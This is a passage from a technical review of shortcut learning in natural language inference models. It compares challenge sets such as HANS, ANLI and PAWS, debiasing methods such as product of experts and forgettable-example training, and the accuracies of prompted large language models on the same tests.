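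If the gap closes and in-domain accuracy stays high, the model could learn the missing skill, but the original data had not taught it. If neither score changes, the difficulty probably lies in the model. If in-domain accuracy falls, the two sets conflict, for example because a cue that works in one fails in the other.

Liu and colleagues trained ESIM and DAM, the two pre-BERT networks, on MNLI, then tried this on five parts of the Stress Test.

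| Part | Gap after fine-tuning | In-domain accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | almost closed | stays high |
| Negation | almost closed | stays high |
| Spelling errors | hardly changes | unchanged |
| Length | hardly changes | unchanged |
| Numerical reasoning | closed | falls substantially |

ESIM needed only 100 pairs, less than 0.03% of the size of MNLI, to close over 90% of the gap on the word-overlap and negation parts. Vocabulary is less likely to explain the spelling result, because a version of ESIM that also takes individual letters as input did no better. The length result means less because ESIM's gap there started at only 2.5 points.

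Later results agree well with this diagnosis. In the re-test by Gupta and colleagues, spelling errors had little effect on the best newer models, which is consistent with a weakness in the older networks. The word-overlap and negation parts were still difficult for the newer models, which were trained on the same SNLI and MNLI pairs. Those pairs still lacked whatever the first 100 challenge pairs had supplied.

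A gap that closes quickly may also reveal a weakness in the test. ESIM closed the whole gap on numerical reasoning after training on 100 pairs, but it is unlikely to have learned arithmetic from so few. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules score over 80% on this part of the test. For example, 35% of its hypotheses contain "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those are neutral. The model had learned patterns in the test that don't hold in MNLI, so its in-domain accuracy fell.

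The same doubt applies to the negation part, even though in-domain accuracy held up there. A model can learn to ignore the one added phrase without getting better at negation in general. Liu and colleagues also warn that the method fails when most challenge pairs have the same label. In the antonym part every pair is a contradiction, so a model can get a perfect score by learning to always answer "contradiction".

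Tests from other tasks produced mixed results too. On adversarial SQuAD, training on 400 examples closed more than 60% of the gap for the question-answering network BiDAF but lowered its score on ordinary SQuAD. The model had probably learned to ignore the last sentence of a paragraph, where the distractor always appears. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) applies the method to RoBERTa-large on an inference task in which the premises are tables. Training on 100 to 300 altered examples improved accuracy on the altered test but lowered it on the original test sets, so the trade-off can affect a large pretrained model too.

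Training results on PAWS and ANLI suggest different causes for their gaps. Training on about 12,000 scrambled questions corrected most of BERT's errors on PAWS-QQP without lowering its accuracy on QQP, so its main problem was the training data. RoBERTa stayed below 50% on rounds 2 and 3 of ANLI even after training on all three rounds. SNLI and MNLI lacked some of what those rounds require, but much of it seems to have been beyond a model of that kind, at least with this amount of data. Both training sets were much larger than Liu and colleagues intended for this kind of test, which makes the ANLI result stronger evidence of a limit in the model and the PAWS result weaker evidence of a gap in the training data.

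### Failures found in old models

Bowman (2022), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, urges caution in reporting how language systems fail. As Gupta and colleagues note, he points out that some researchers still use the smaller BERT model from 2018 as a baseline, although larger and better-pretrained models fit on a single graphics processor. A failure of BERT may be weak evidence of what a current model would do.

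BERT's score on the lexical overlap pairs in HANS is no longer good evidence that NLI classifiers in general ignore word order, because better models have largely overcome this problem on the test. Breaking NLI and the spelling tests have similar histories.

Other failures have persisted in newer models. Gupta and colleagues ran their re-test partly because researchers had neglected stronger baselines, leaving it unclear whether those models would fail too. PAWS-QQP and ANLI stayed hard for every model they fine-tuned. Bowman's warning is a good reason to repeat an old test on a newer model, but not to assume that the newer model will pass.

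The models in the re-test date from 2023 or earlier, and prompted language models have since scored higher on ANLI. A reported gap therefore needs the model and its training data listed with it, because either can change the result.

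## Training methods that narrow the gap

A developer who suspects a shortcut can add training pairs that contradict it, change the training procedure so that such pairs count for more, or switch to a different training set. Each approach has raised accuracy on HANS by ten points or more in at least one experiment. The improvement often does not carry over to challenge sets the method did not target, and many of the methods lower in-domain accuracy by up to a point or so.

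### Adding pairs like those in the test

Tu and colleagues found that models trained on HANS examples soon label every HANS pair correctly. But the training and test pairs come from the same thirty templates, so a perfect score may only mean that a model has learned to label those templates.

ANLI's training pairs are more varied. RoBERTa trained on SNLI and MNLI gets 31.1% on the three ANLI test rounds combined. When Nie and colleagues added FEVER and all the ANLI training pairs, this rose to 53.7%, while accuracy on SNLI stayed at 92.6% and accuracy on MNLI's matched genres went from 90.8% to 91.0%. Adding only FEVER gave 32.8%, so nearly all of the gain comes from ANLI. Adding the ANLI pairs also improved BERT's accuracy on ANLI, but lowered its MNLI accuracy from 86.7% to 85.6%.

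ANLI's three rounds also test whether a gain carries over. BERT trained on SNLI, MNLI and the first two rounds gets 33.4% on round 3, no better than guessing. Adding round 3's own training pairs raises this to 46.1%. Nobody selected the round 3 test pairs to fool BERT, so selection cannot explain the 33.4%, though the new genres in round 3 may. The data carried over better between the two Wikipedia rounds, where adding round 2's training pairs raised BERT's accuracy on round 1 from 44.2% to 57.3%.

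Counterfactual revisions like those in SNLI CAD are a more targeted kind of extra data. When both versions of an edited pair are in the training set, a model gains less from relying on the hypothesis alone. But the model sees only the contrasts that the editors thought of. Joshi and He (2022) found that the benefit depends on the type of edit. A set of revisions can also have regularities of its own. For these reasons, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) kept their own edited pairs out of training in *UNMASK*.

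### Synthetic pairs

A language model can write new training pairs cheaply, but it may reproduce the shortcuts in the data it learned from. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, tested this with Llama-2-7B, an open language model with 7 billion weights. They fine-tuned one copy on MNLI as a classifier and another to write MNLI-style pairs for a given label. The second copy wrote 1.8 million pairs, which nobody checked. They then trained the classifier further on up to 73,080 of these pairs and compared the results with training on the same number of original MNLI pairs. They did this from six starting points, ranging from a classifier with no MNLI training to one trained on the full set.

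The expected rise in accuracy on MNLI and fall on HANS occurred only for the classifier that had started with 20,000 MNLI pairs. The fully trained classifier also lost a good deal of accuracy on HANS, but the loss did not grow steadily with the number of synthetic pairs. In most settings, the original pairs raised HANS accuracy more, or lowered it less, than the synthetic ones did. This irregular pattern is hard to interpret because HANS scores also vary between training runs.

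Zhang and Pavlick's counts suggest one reason the harm was limited. The table covers pairs whose premise contains every word of the hypothesis.

| | Original MNLI | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 391,722 | 1,819,813 |
| Full overlap, entailed | 2,139 | 24,360 |
| Full overlap, not entailed | 241 | 2,194 |
| Share of full-overlap pairs that are entailed | 89.9% | 91.7% |
| Counterexamples per 10,000 pairs | 6.2 | 12.1 |

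The overlap shortcut is slightly more reliable in the synthetic data, but counterexamples to it are about twice as common. If a model needs a certain number of counterexamples to learn from, the two differences may partly cancel out. (Since nobody checked the labels, some of the 2,194 may be mistakes.)

Zhang and Pavlick also selected a deliberately one-sided sample in which every entailed pair had full overlap and no other pair did. Training on it pushed the classifier's accuracy on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs in HANS towards zero, so synthetic data can do serious harm. The generator's ordinary output was much less one-sided, but it did not narrow the gap either. This is unsurprising, since the generator was trained to imitate MNLI and nobody had steered it towards the pairs that MNLI lacks.

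### Training beside a biased model

Instead of adding counterexamples, a developer can give more weight to those already in the training set. A product of experts does this with the help of a second, deliberately weak model. The developer first trains a small classifier on surface features such as word overlap, so that it can learn only the shortcut. The main model then trains with the biased model's predictions multiplied into its own:

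p(y) = p_main(y) · p_bias(y) / Σₖ p_main(k) · p_bias(k),

where y is a label and the sum runs over all the labels k. The loss is −log p(y) for the correct label, and training changes only the main model. At test time the developer discards the biased model and uses p_main alone.

Suppose a hypothesis reuses the words of its premise, and the biased model gives entailment a probability of 0.8 and the other two labels 0.1 each. At the start of training, the main model gives each label 1/3, so the normalized product is also 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The loss is −ln 0.8 = 0.22 if the correct label is entailment and −ln 0.1 = 2.30 if it is neutral. Ordinary training would start with a loss of 1.10 in both cases.

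Each training step raises the main model's score for the correct label in proportion to the steepness of the loss, 1 − p(y), which is 0.2 for the entailment pair and 0.9 for the neutral pair. The counterexample therefore has 4.5 times as much effect as the pair that follows the shortcut, whereas in ordinary training both would have the same effect. The main model also has to give the correct label a very high probability to outweigh the biased model. Even when it gives neutral 0.8 and the other labels 0.1 each, the combined probability of neutral is only 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.08 + 0.01) = 0.47.

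The same mechanism also lowers in-domain accuracy. About 90% of MNLI pairs with full overlap are entailments, so overlap is a useful cue on that dataset. When the partner model accounts for this cue during training, the main model cannot use it at test time and mislabels some ordinary pairs that it would otherwise have gotten right.

Reweighting instead multiplies each pair's loss by one minus the biased model's probability for the correct label, which gives fixed weights of 0.2 and 0.9 in the example above. The learned mixin of Clark and colleagues (2019) is a product of experts in which the main model also learns how much weight to give the biased model's prediction for each pair. Confidence regularisation, from Utama and colleagues (2020), still uses every pair but trains the main model to be less confident on those where the biased model gives the correct label a high probability.

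### Further training on forgotten pairs

All of these methods work best if someone already knows the shortcut and can build a biased model around it. Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, looked for counterexamples without specifying a shortcut in advance. They trained a weak classifier for five passes and recorded after each pass which training pairs it labelled correctly. They called a pair forgettable if the classifier labelled it correctly and later got it wrong, or never labelled it correctly.

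Their simplest classifier averages the word vectors of each sentence and ignores word order. It gets 64.0% on MNLI, and about one in six training pairs (63,390) is forgettable for it. These pairs tend to contradict the known shortcuts. In MNLI as a whole, the sentences in entailed pairs share an average of 33% of their combined vocabulary, compared with 22% for other pairs. Among the forgettable pairs, the average is 26% for entailed pairs and 30% for the others. Negation words, normally a sign of contradiction, are also slightly less common in the forgettable contradictions than in the other forgettable pairs.

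Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on all of MNLI for three passes and then, at a lower learning rate, on the forgettable pairs alone for three more. The table compares this with the methods described above, using figures the team compiled from earlier papers. All the results are for the smaller BERT model.

| Training method | MNLI (%) | HANS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 84.4 | 62.9 |
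| Learned mixin | 84.3 | 64.0 |
| Product of experts | 84.0 | 66.5 |
| Confidence regularisation | 84.3 | 69.1 |
| Reweighting | 83.5 | 69.2 |
| Further training on forgettable pairs | 83.1 | 70.5 |
| Further training on as many random pairs | 84.3 | 63.6 |

The last row shows that three more passes are not enough by themselves and that the choice of pairs matters. Extra training on the forgettable pairs raises accuracy by 7.6 points on HANS and lowers it by 1.3 on MNLI, so on a mixture of the two kinds of input it would reduce total errors only if more than about one pair in seven resembled those in HANS. Confidence regularisation gives most of the same gain on HANS with almost no loss on MNLI. On QQP, however, it lowered accuracy by about two points, while raising it by 5.5 on PAWS.

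The second phase works only after the first. When Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues trained BERT on only the 63,390 forgettable pairs, it reached 68.2% on MNLI, compared with 79.9% for a random set of the same size. When they used the 17,748 pairs that BERT itself had forgotten, it scored 49.6% on MNLI and 37.9% on HANS, where its score was well below chance. A set made up of a model's own failures probably contains many wrong labels and too few ordinary pairs to learn the task from.

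Part of the improvement on HANS may come from a changed threshold for predicting entailment rather than a better grasp of grammar. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues found that ordinary BERT can separate the entailed HANS pairs from the others to some extent, but only if the probability required to predict entailment is set very high. After the second phase, the usual cutoff of 0.5 worked best. The model had become less likely to predict entailment when words overlap, which helps on HANS whether or not the model had learned more about who did what.

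Training on forgettable QQP pairs raised accuracy on PAWS-QQP from 34.5% to 48.8% for BERT and from 48.4% to 65.2% for the larger version of XLNet. Accuracy on QQP fell from 90.9% to 89.0% for BERT and by 1.4 points for XLNet. The PAWS-QQP gains are also open to doubt, because always answering "no" scores about 69% there, so a model can gain this much by rejecting more pairs of every kind. BERT improved far more, to 85.0%, when trained with the 12,000 scrambled questions.

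### Finding the shortcuts automatically

Ravuru and Srivastava built UNMASK to identify the shortcuts without human help. GPT-4o was given 5,000 MNLI pairs without their labels and generated 625 surface features, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair. The system then discarded faulty code, duplicates and features that did not predict a label on two separate parts of the data, which left ten. Three measure word overlap and are associated with entailment. Six involve words such as "not", "never" and "always" and are associated with contradiction. The last is a hypothesis more than one and a half times as long as its premise, which is associated with neutral.

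A trained model may not use every feature that predicts the label in the data. To test which features models use, Ravuru and Srivastava had GPT-4o rewrite pairs to remove a feature while keeping the label, then measured how much the model's prediction changed. For example, removing word overlap of more than half lowered the predicted probability of entailment by about 13 points. BERT relied on nine of the ten features and RoBERTa on six. A human reviewer agreed that the label was unchanged in 45 of 50 rewritten NLI pairs.

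They then used the features to train a biased model for a product of experts, so the product-of-experts rows below are UNMASK's results, not a rival method's. The weighted version also gives more weight to rare combinations of a feature and a label. Each figure is an average over three training runs, and the total includes the standard deviation across them.

| Model and training | Lexical overlap, non-entailed (%) | Subsequence, non-entailed (%) | Constituent, non-entailed (%) | HANS total (%) |
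|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 9.5 | 1.4 | 5.3 | 52.4 ± 1.7 |
| BERT, product of experts | 54.3 | 15.3 | 29.0 | 63.8 ± 4.1 |
| BERT, weighted version | 55.5 | 19.3 | 34.7 | 65.0 ± 4.4 |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 80.5 | 30.2 | 40.7 | 74.5 ± 1.4 |
| RoBERTa, product of experts | 88.4 | 36.4 | 52.0 | 78.0 ± 1.1 |
| RoBERTa, weighted version | 90.2 | 39.8 | 55.2 | 78.6 ± 0.6 |

The product of experts adds 11.4 points to BERT's total and lowers its MNLI accuracy from 84.6% to 83.7%. The gain is too large to be chance variation across three runs, but its size is uncertain. On the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs, the three BERT runs scored 37%, 51% and 75%. With that much variation, the weighted version's one-point lead is too small to be meaningful.

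UNMASK's baseline is also low. Ordinary BERT gets 62.9% in the experiments of Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues, only a point below UNMASK's product of experts. The baseline may be low because Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT in batches of 1,024 pairs. Five passes through MNLI then take about 1,900 weight updates, compared with about 37,000 for three passes in the usual batches of 32. Models are slow to learn from rare counterexamples, so a short training schedule could leave more room for the special method to improve accuracy.

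It is less clear how much the automatic search contributes. Ravuru and Srivastava repeated the product of experts using the ten single words most associated with a label as features, and BERT still scored 60.5% on HANS in a single run. On the lexical overlap pairs it scored 40%, below UNMASK's average of 54% but above the lowest of UNMASK's three runs.

Changing the model helped more than changing the training method. RoBERTa-base is about the same size as BERT, yet with ordinary training it scores almost ten points higher than the best version of BERT in the table. It also gains less from the special training, about four points.

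Two other methods that Ravuru and Srivastava tried show that a repair can't be judged only by accuracy on the non-entailed pairs. LEACE removes the directions in a network's internal representation that encode the listed features. It raised RoBERTa's accuracy on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs to 94.9%, the best score of any method, but accuracy on entailed pairs fell to 59.0%, which brought the HANS total below that of ordinary training. It also lowered BERT's MNLI accuracy by about 15 points. Deep Feature Reweighting keeps the network fixed and retrains only the final layer on balanced groups of pairs. It made BERT's predictions about 60% less sensitive to the listed features, but it brought no worthwhile gain on HANS and lowered MNLI accuracy by 3.4 points.

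### Gains that stay on one test

Models that rely on word overlap do poorly on both HANS and PAWS, so a method that raises accuracy on both has corrected one shortcut on two tasks. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues also tested their improved BERT models on the Stress Test, ANLI and the matched half of MNLI-hard. The models further trained on the forgettable pairs from the classifier that ignores word order did no better than ordinary BERT on any of the three.

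They suspected that these sets involve other shortcuts, which a different weak model would have to expose. For MNLI-hard, they trained a recurrent network on the hypotheses alone and used the pairs that it forgot. BERT's accuracy on MNLI-hard then rose slightly, from 76.5% to 78.0%. The approach can thus be adapted to another shortcut, but someone has to know which one, and the method was supposed to work without that knowledge.

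UNMASK's features include negation words as well as overlap, and the benefit extends to both. The hardest group in MNLI's matched development set is the 87 neutral pairs whose hypothesis contains a negation word. With the product of experts, BERT's accuracy on them rises from 62.1% to 71.3%, or about eight more correct answers, and RoBERTa's from 71.3% to 77.0%. But RoBERTa trained this way scores only 31.8%, 27.4% and 29.8% on the three rounds of ANLI, where guessing would give 33%. Its accuracy on SNLI, an ordinary out-of-domain test for a model trained on MNLI, is 84.7%, nearly the same as with ordinary training (84.3%).

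One would expect this if each method removes only the shortcut it can detect. Most ANLI pairs require outside facts, arithmetic or careful reading of a long passage, and a model doesn't learn to handle these by relying less on word overlap.

### WANLI, a training set built around difficult pairs

Alisa Liu and colleagues (2022) built WANLI from the pairs in MNLI that a classifier found ambiguous, meaning its confidence in the correct label fluctuated during training. They grouped each of these pairs with similar ones that had the same label and prompted the language model GPT-3 to write new pairs on the same pattern. An automatic filter kept the new pairs most likely to be ambiguous too, and crowd workers revised them where necessary and chose the final labels. Like the method based on forgetting, this one uses a classifier's behaviour during training to find useful pairs, but it then generates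 new pairs like them. It also uses prompts that steer the generator towards difficult patterns and has people check the results, two safeguards that Zhang and Pavlick's synthetic data lacked.

Gupta and colleagues trained T5-11B on WANLI. It reached 78.3% accuracy in-domain and did better on the subsequence and constituent parts of HANS than accurate models trained on SNLI or MNLI. If it does as well on the easier lexical overlap part as T5-11B trained on SNLI, its overall HANS accuracy is about 92%, well above the 80% ceiling for the older training sets.

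On ANLI the improvement in accuracy is modest, although the gap shrinks a great deal.

| Test | Best accuracy, older training data (%) | Gap (points) | Accuracy, WANLI (%) | Gap, WANLI (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI, round 1 | 66.0 | 26.1 | 70.1 | 8.2 |
| ANLI, round 2 | 53.5 | 38.6 | 58.9 | 19.4 |
| ANLI, round 3 | 49.6 | 42.5 | 52.7 | 25.6 |
| Breaking NLI | 97.9 | −6.7 | 78.3 | 0.0 |

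Training on WANLI narrows the gap on ANLI round 3 by 16.9 points. Only 3.1 of those points come from higher accuracy on round 3. The other 13.8 come from lower in-domain accuracy, which is 78.3% on WANLI compared with 92.1% on SNLI. In-domain accuracy is lower because WANLI's test pairs are difficult by design.

A small gap can even go with a much worse result. On Breaking NLI the WANLI model has no gap at all, but it gets more than one pair in five wrong, while the best older model gets one in fifty wrong. (The published accuracy equals the in-domain figure to the decimal, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.)

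SNLI-hard raises the same problem. Gupta and colleagues list it among the sets on which the WANLI model does not break, based on the gap between its in-domain and SNLI-hard accuracy. The model scores 78.3% in-domain, so a gap of 4.2 points would mean 74.1% on SNLI-hard. The best model trained on older data has a larger gap, 6.6 points, but labels 85.5% of the SNLI-hard pairs correctly. To match it, the WANLI model would have to score seven points higher on SNLI-hard than on its own test set.

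Some of that difference may reflect SNLI's labeling conventions rather than ability. Its labels assume that both sentences describe the same scene, which a model trained on other data has had less chance to learn. The difference still matters for inputs that resemble SNLI, because the model with the larger gap would make fewer mistakes on them. Accuracy on the same test pairs is a safer basis than the gap for choosing between classifiers trained on different datasets.

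## Large language models given the same tests by prompting

A language model can also label sentence pairs without fine-tuning, from a prompt that describes the task. The prompt may contain a few solved examples (few-shot prompting) or none (zero-shot prompting). Classifiers trained on different datasets are already easier to choose between by their accuracies than by the gap between in-domain and challenge-set accuracy. That gap is even harder to define for a prompted model, which may have no training set for the task.

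### What in-domain means without fine-tuning

If the prompt contains solved examples, the obvious in-domain test is the dataset they came from. *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning* (Honda and Oka, 2025) puts eight SNLI pairs in the prompt and treats SNLI as in-domain and HANS as a challenge set. But eight pairs give a model far less to learn a shortcut from than SNLI's 550,000 training pairs. The eight pairs mainly show the answer format and give some indication of how SNLI separates neutral from contradiction.

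When the prompt contains no examples, no dataset is in-domain in this sense. Researchers usually report SNLI or MNLI accuracy for comparison, but the model may already have trained on labelled pairs from either set, and developers often don't publish what they trained on.

The gap between SNLI and HANS accuracy can even be negative. In Honda and Oka's experiments, DeepSeek-R1-8B, a small model that writes out its reasoning before answering, gets 59.6% on SNLI and 74.7% on HANS. HANS has only two labels, so guessing scores higher there. But on a scale where guessing is 0 and a perfect score is 100, the model still does better on HANS, with 49 against 39 on SNLI. The model is poor at labelling SNLI's photo captions, so the negative gap is not a sign of robustness.

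### Results from 2025 and 2026

The highest ANLI accuracy found for a prompted model is 77.9%, reported by Talman and Chatzikyriakidis in 2026. A search found no HANS, ANLI or PAWS results for the strongest models of autumn 2026, so how well those models do on these tests is unknown. Honda and Oka cover more of the challenge sets, but they tested models released in 2024 and early 2025.

They used eight examples per prompt and up to 500 test pairs per set, and averaged the results over four random choices of prompt examples and test pairs. The prompt examples came from SNLI for HANS, from QQP for PAWS, and from the ANLI round 1 training data for all three rounds of ANLI. The last row of the table gives the best fine-tuned results from the re-test by Gupta and colleagues. All figures are accuracies in percent.

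| Model | SNLI | HANS | ANLI 1 | ANLI 2 | ANLI 3 | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.0 | 88.1 | 70.7 | 61.1 | 61.6 | 83.7 | 65.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.8 | 86.9 | 74.0 | 64.5 | 64.1 | 83.0 | 65.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87.2 | 73.1 | 69.2 | 61.7 | 59.5 | 81.1 | 58.1 |
| Phi-4, 14 billion weights | 85.5 | 81.0 | 70.3 | 60.3 | 61.3 | 81.1 | 69.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 59.6 | 74.7 | 55.9 | 49.1 | 49.9 | 74.3 | 48.6 |
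| Best fine-tuned, no challenge data | 92.1 | at most 80 | 66.0 | 53.5 | 49.6 | 93.1 | 50.9 |

Four of the five prompted models beat the best fine-tuned classifier on every round of ANLI, but none beats it on SNLI. The prompted models were given eight ANLI examples and the classifier none, but this cannot explain much of the difference. GPT-4o also beats XLNet by 3, 10 and 13 points on the three rounds, even though Nie and colleagues fine-tuned XLNet on all of ANLI's training pairs.

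On PAWS, four of the five prompted models do better than the best fine-tuned classifier, but their accuracy is still poor. Honda and Oka follow an earlier experiment that used the Quora part, where always answering "no" scores about 69% or more. GPT-4o scores only 65.2%. If it accepts every true paraphrase, it rejects about half of the non-paraphrases, and if it accepts only 70% of the true ones, it rejects 63% of the non-paraphrases. BERT reached 85.0% after training on 12,000 scrambled questions, so on this test a small model with suitable training data beats a much larger prompted one.

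*When Does Meaning Backfire?* compares GPT-4o, prompted without examples, with BERT fine-tuned on MNLI. GPT-4o gets 91% on MNLI and 82% on HANS, while BERT gets 84% and 52%. But BERT is a weak baseline, since the best fine-tuned models also get about 91% on MNLI and at most 80% on HANS, two points below GPT-4o's score in this experiment.

The same study shows that a prompt can raise a HANS score for the wrong reason. Adding an abstract meaning representation, a graph of who does what in a sentence, to the text of each pair raised GPT-4o's HANS accuracy to 87% but lowered its MNLI accuracy to 75%. The graphs exaggerate small differences in wording, so the model answered "not entailed" more often, which helps on HANS but hurts on ordinary pairs.

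### Accuracy by type of shortcut

*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports results separately for each type of shortcut. Unlike HANS totals, these results show which shortcuts still mislead a prompted model. The paper's Shortcut Suite has 3,000 ordinary MNLI pairs, 3,000 pairs from each part of HANS, and altered versions of the MNLI pairs. The negation test adds a phrase such as "and green is not red" to the hypothesis, much as the Stress Test does.

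The table gives zero-shot accuracy in percent. The entailed column averages accuracy over the three parts of HANS, and the next three columns cover only non-entailed pairs.

| Model | MNLI | HANS, entailed | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.6 | 96.4 | 100.0 | 73.5 | 80.0 | 54.3 |
| Gemini-Pro | 76.2 | 82.6 | 97.7 | 48.6 | 47.2 | 53.1 |
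| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.7 | 65.2 | 83.8 | 58.3 | 40.2 | 39.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 49.4 | 53.5 | 96.2 | 73.9 | 75.9 | 38.1 |
| Llama-2-Chat, 70 billion | 57.7 | 68.8 | 40.7 | 53.8 | 34.9 | 52.4 |
| Llama-2-Chat, 13 billion | 54.3 | 98.2 | 42.2 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 54.6 |
| Llama-2-Chat, 7 billion | 42.1 | 70.1 | 40.0 | 46.4 | 25.4 | 37.7 |

GPT-4 is weak on the same constructions as the fine-tuned classifiers. It has no trouble with word order but wrongly labels about a quarter of the non-entailed subsequence pairs and a fifth of the non-entailed constituent pairs as entailed. RoBERTa, fine-tuned on MNLI by Ravuru and Srivastava, shows a similar pattern with lower accuracy. Since GPT-4 was not fine-tuned on MNLI for this test, MNLI's lack of counterexamples is probably not the only reason these constructions are hard.

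Mistral-7B seems to match GPT-4 on the non-entailed pairs, but it gets only about half of the entailed ones right. Its high scores on the non-entailed pairs may therefore come partly from a tendency to label any pair as non-entailed. Llama-2 13B, by contrast, labels nearly every pair in the subsequence and constituent parts as entailed.

Prompting does worst relative to fine-tuning on the negation test. The added phrase lowers GPT-4's accuracy by 31 points, while the best fine-tuned classifiers lose about 14 on the similar part of the Stress Test. GPT-4's accuracy also falls to 67.4% when repeated tautologies are scattered through the pair, and to 70.0% when a program rewrites the premise in biblical English. Some of the last drop may come from rewrites that changed the premise's meaning as well as its style.

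### Reasoning before the answer, and model size

Yuan and colleagues ran each test with four kinds of prompt. Chain-of-thought prompts asked for a step-by-step analysis before the label. Few-shot prompts included three solved MNLI examples, and the chain-of-thought version added analyses written by GPT-4. These are the averages of each model's six HANS accuracies, in percent.

| Model | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Zero-shot with reasoning | Few-shot with reasoning |
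|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 90 | 91 | 91 | 90 |
| Gemini-Pro | 74 | 74 | 70 | 66 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 63 | 59 | 65 | 69 |
| Mistral-7B | 68 | 70 | 75 | 64 |
| Llama-2-Chat, 70 billion | 56 | 51 | 59 | 64 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought prompting notably reduces reliance on shortcuts. The HANS totals only partly support this, since chain-of-thought prompting helps GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama-2 but makes no difference to GPT-4 and lowers Gemini-Pro's score. The evidence is stronger for negation, where GPT-4's score rises from 54.3% zero-shot to 67.3% with examples that include reasoning.

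GPT-4 scores about the same however the question is phrased, while Mistral-7B's score varies by eleven points. This fits Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' finding that models answer more consistently on tasks they do well. On film reviews, the models they tested were 95% to 97% accurate, and each gave the same answer to all 24 versions of a prompt for 81% to 94% of the examples.

Yuan and colleagues also conclude that larger models rely on shortcuts more, unless they reason first. The clearest evidence comes from Llama-2 with three solved examples in the prompt. Its accuracy on non-entailed lexical overlap pairs falls from 75.3% for the 7-billion-weight version to 48.5% for the 13-billion version and 3.6% for the 70-billion version. But with the same prompt, the smallest version gets only 40.2% on ordinary MNLI pairs, so it has hardly learned the task, and its HANS results have little to do with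 avoiding a shortcut. Without examples, the largest Llama-2 does better than the middle one on two of the three parts of HANS. The size effect looks more like a problem with how this family responds to a few examples than a general rule.

Few published tests cover newer reasoning models. The closest result to HANS comes from *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025), which asks questions about sentences with clauses nested inside one another, as in its title. On the hard questions about the most deeply nested plausible sentences in its comparison, Claude scores 18.0% without extended reasoning and 58.8% with it. On implausible sentences, where general knowledge doesn't help identify who did what, its score rises from 15.6% to 60.8%. Reasoning evidently helps a model follow sentence structure, but Claude still got about two in five of these questions wrong when using it.

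### How many examples, and which ones

*Lost in Inference* varies the number of examples more widely. Madaan and colleagues tested six base models, which are pretrained but not trained further to follow instructions. Three were Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights, and three came from the Mistral family. Each prompt listed the labels as multiple-choice options, and the model's answer was the option letter it gave the highest probability.

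Without examples, all six models did badly on SNLI, MNLI, HANS and round 3 of ANLI. One example improved their accuracy considerably, three or four brought most of the remaining gain, and accuracy levelled off at about ten. The format probably explains part of the zero-shot failure, since base models aren't trained to answer multiple-choice questions with a letter. On ANLI, the larger models did far better than fine-tuned BERT, but none got above 70%.

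Results for the same model can differ between research teams. With eight examples, Mistral-7B scores 56.2% on HANS in the experiments of Gupta and colleagues. It scores 54.0% in *Using Natural Language Explanations to Improve Robustness of In-context Learning* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023), and 70% with three examples in the experiments of Yuan and colleagues. The first two scores are close to the 50% expected from guessing, while the third is well above it. The prompts and examples differed, and the versions of the model may have too.

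In 2026, Dikaios and colleagues directly tested how the choice of examples in a prompt affects results. They prompted five models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on MNLI and QNLI, using ten random sets of examples. They used no challenge sets, but their results show how easily a poor prompt can be mistaken for poor inference. Phi-4-mini gave nearly every MNLI pair the same label when the prompt had few examples, but reached 80.7% with fifteen.

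A single example can also pull the answers towards some labels. Dikaios and colleagues measured this with the total variation distance between the labels a model gives and the correct ones,

TVD = ½ Σₖ |pₖ − tₖ|,

where pₖ is the share of pairs that the model gives label k and tₖ is the true share. With three equally common labels, a model that always gives the same answer has a distance of 0.67. After one neutral example, the smallest model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights, had a distance of 0.61 on MNLI. After one entailed example it was 0.28. For most of the models, an entailed example worked best.

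The best of the five, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, reached 80.9% on MNLI with fifteen examples, below the 84.6% of fine-tuned BERT. A small fine-tuned encoder is therefore hard to beat with a prompted model of this size when the test pairs are ordinary ones from the same source as the training data.

*Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026) found the same collapse on an NLI test about negation, this time with no examples in the prompt. Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 labelled nearly all inputs as true, while Qwen3-8B, Phi-4 Mini and Gemma 3 followed the task reliably. Low accuracy from a small prompted model may therefore mean it never used one of the labels, which is worth checking before attributing the errors to a shortcut.

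Prompts can also include examples found by searching for training pairs similar to the test pair. Honda and Oka tried this with a pool of up to 44,000 pairs. GPT-4o's score rose from 65.2% to 72.3% on PAWS but fell from 88.1% to 85.4% on HANS and from 61.1% to 58.7% on round 2 of ANLI. The PAWS gain may be partly an artefact, because the PAWS pairs come from QQP questions and a search through QQP could find the original question or a close variant.

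### Explanations in the prompt

The solved examples in a prompt can include explanations of their labels. He et al. tried this with five models. They gave GPT-3.5-Turbo a few explanations written by people, had it write more for other examples, and put eight of the explained examples in each prompt. The model being tested then wrote an explanation along with its label.

All five models improved on HANS and ANLI, by about four to eight points. Human-written explanations helped less, and they lowered HANS accuracy for four of the five models. Explanations that GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote without human examples lowered ANLI accuracy for four models; Llama-2's fell from 54.2% to 35.8%. The quality or style of the explanation matters, and three of four human raters preferred the explanations GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote from human examples to those written by people.

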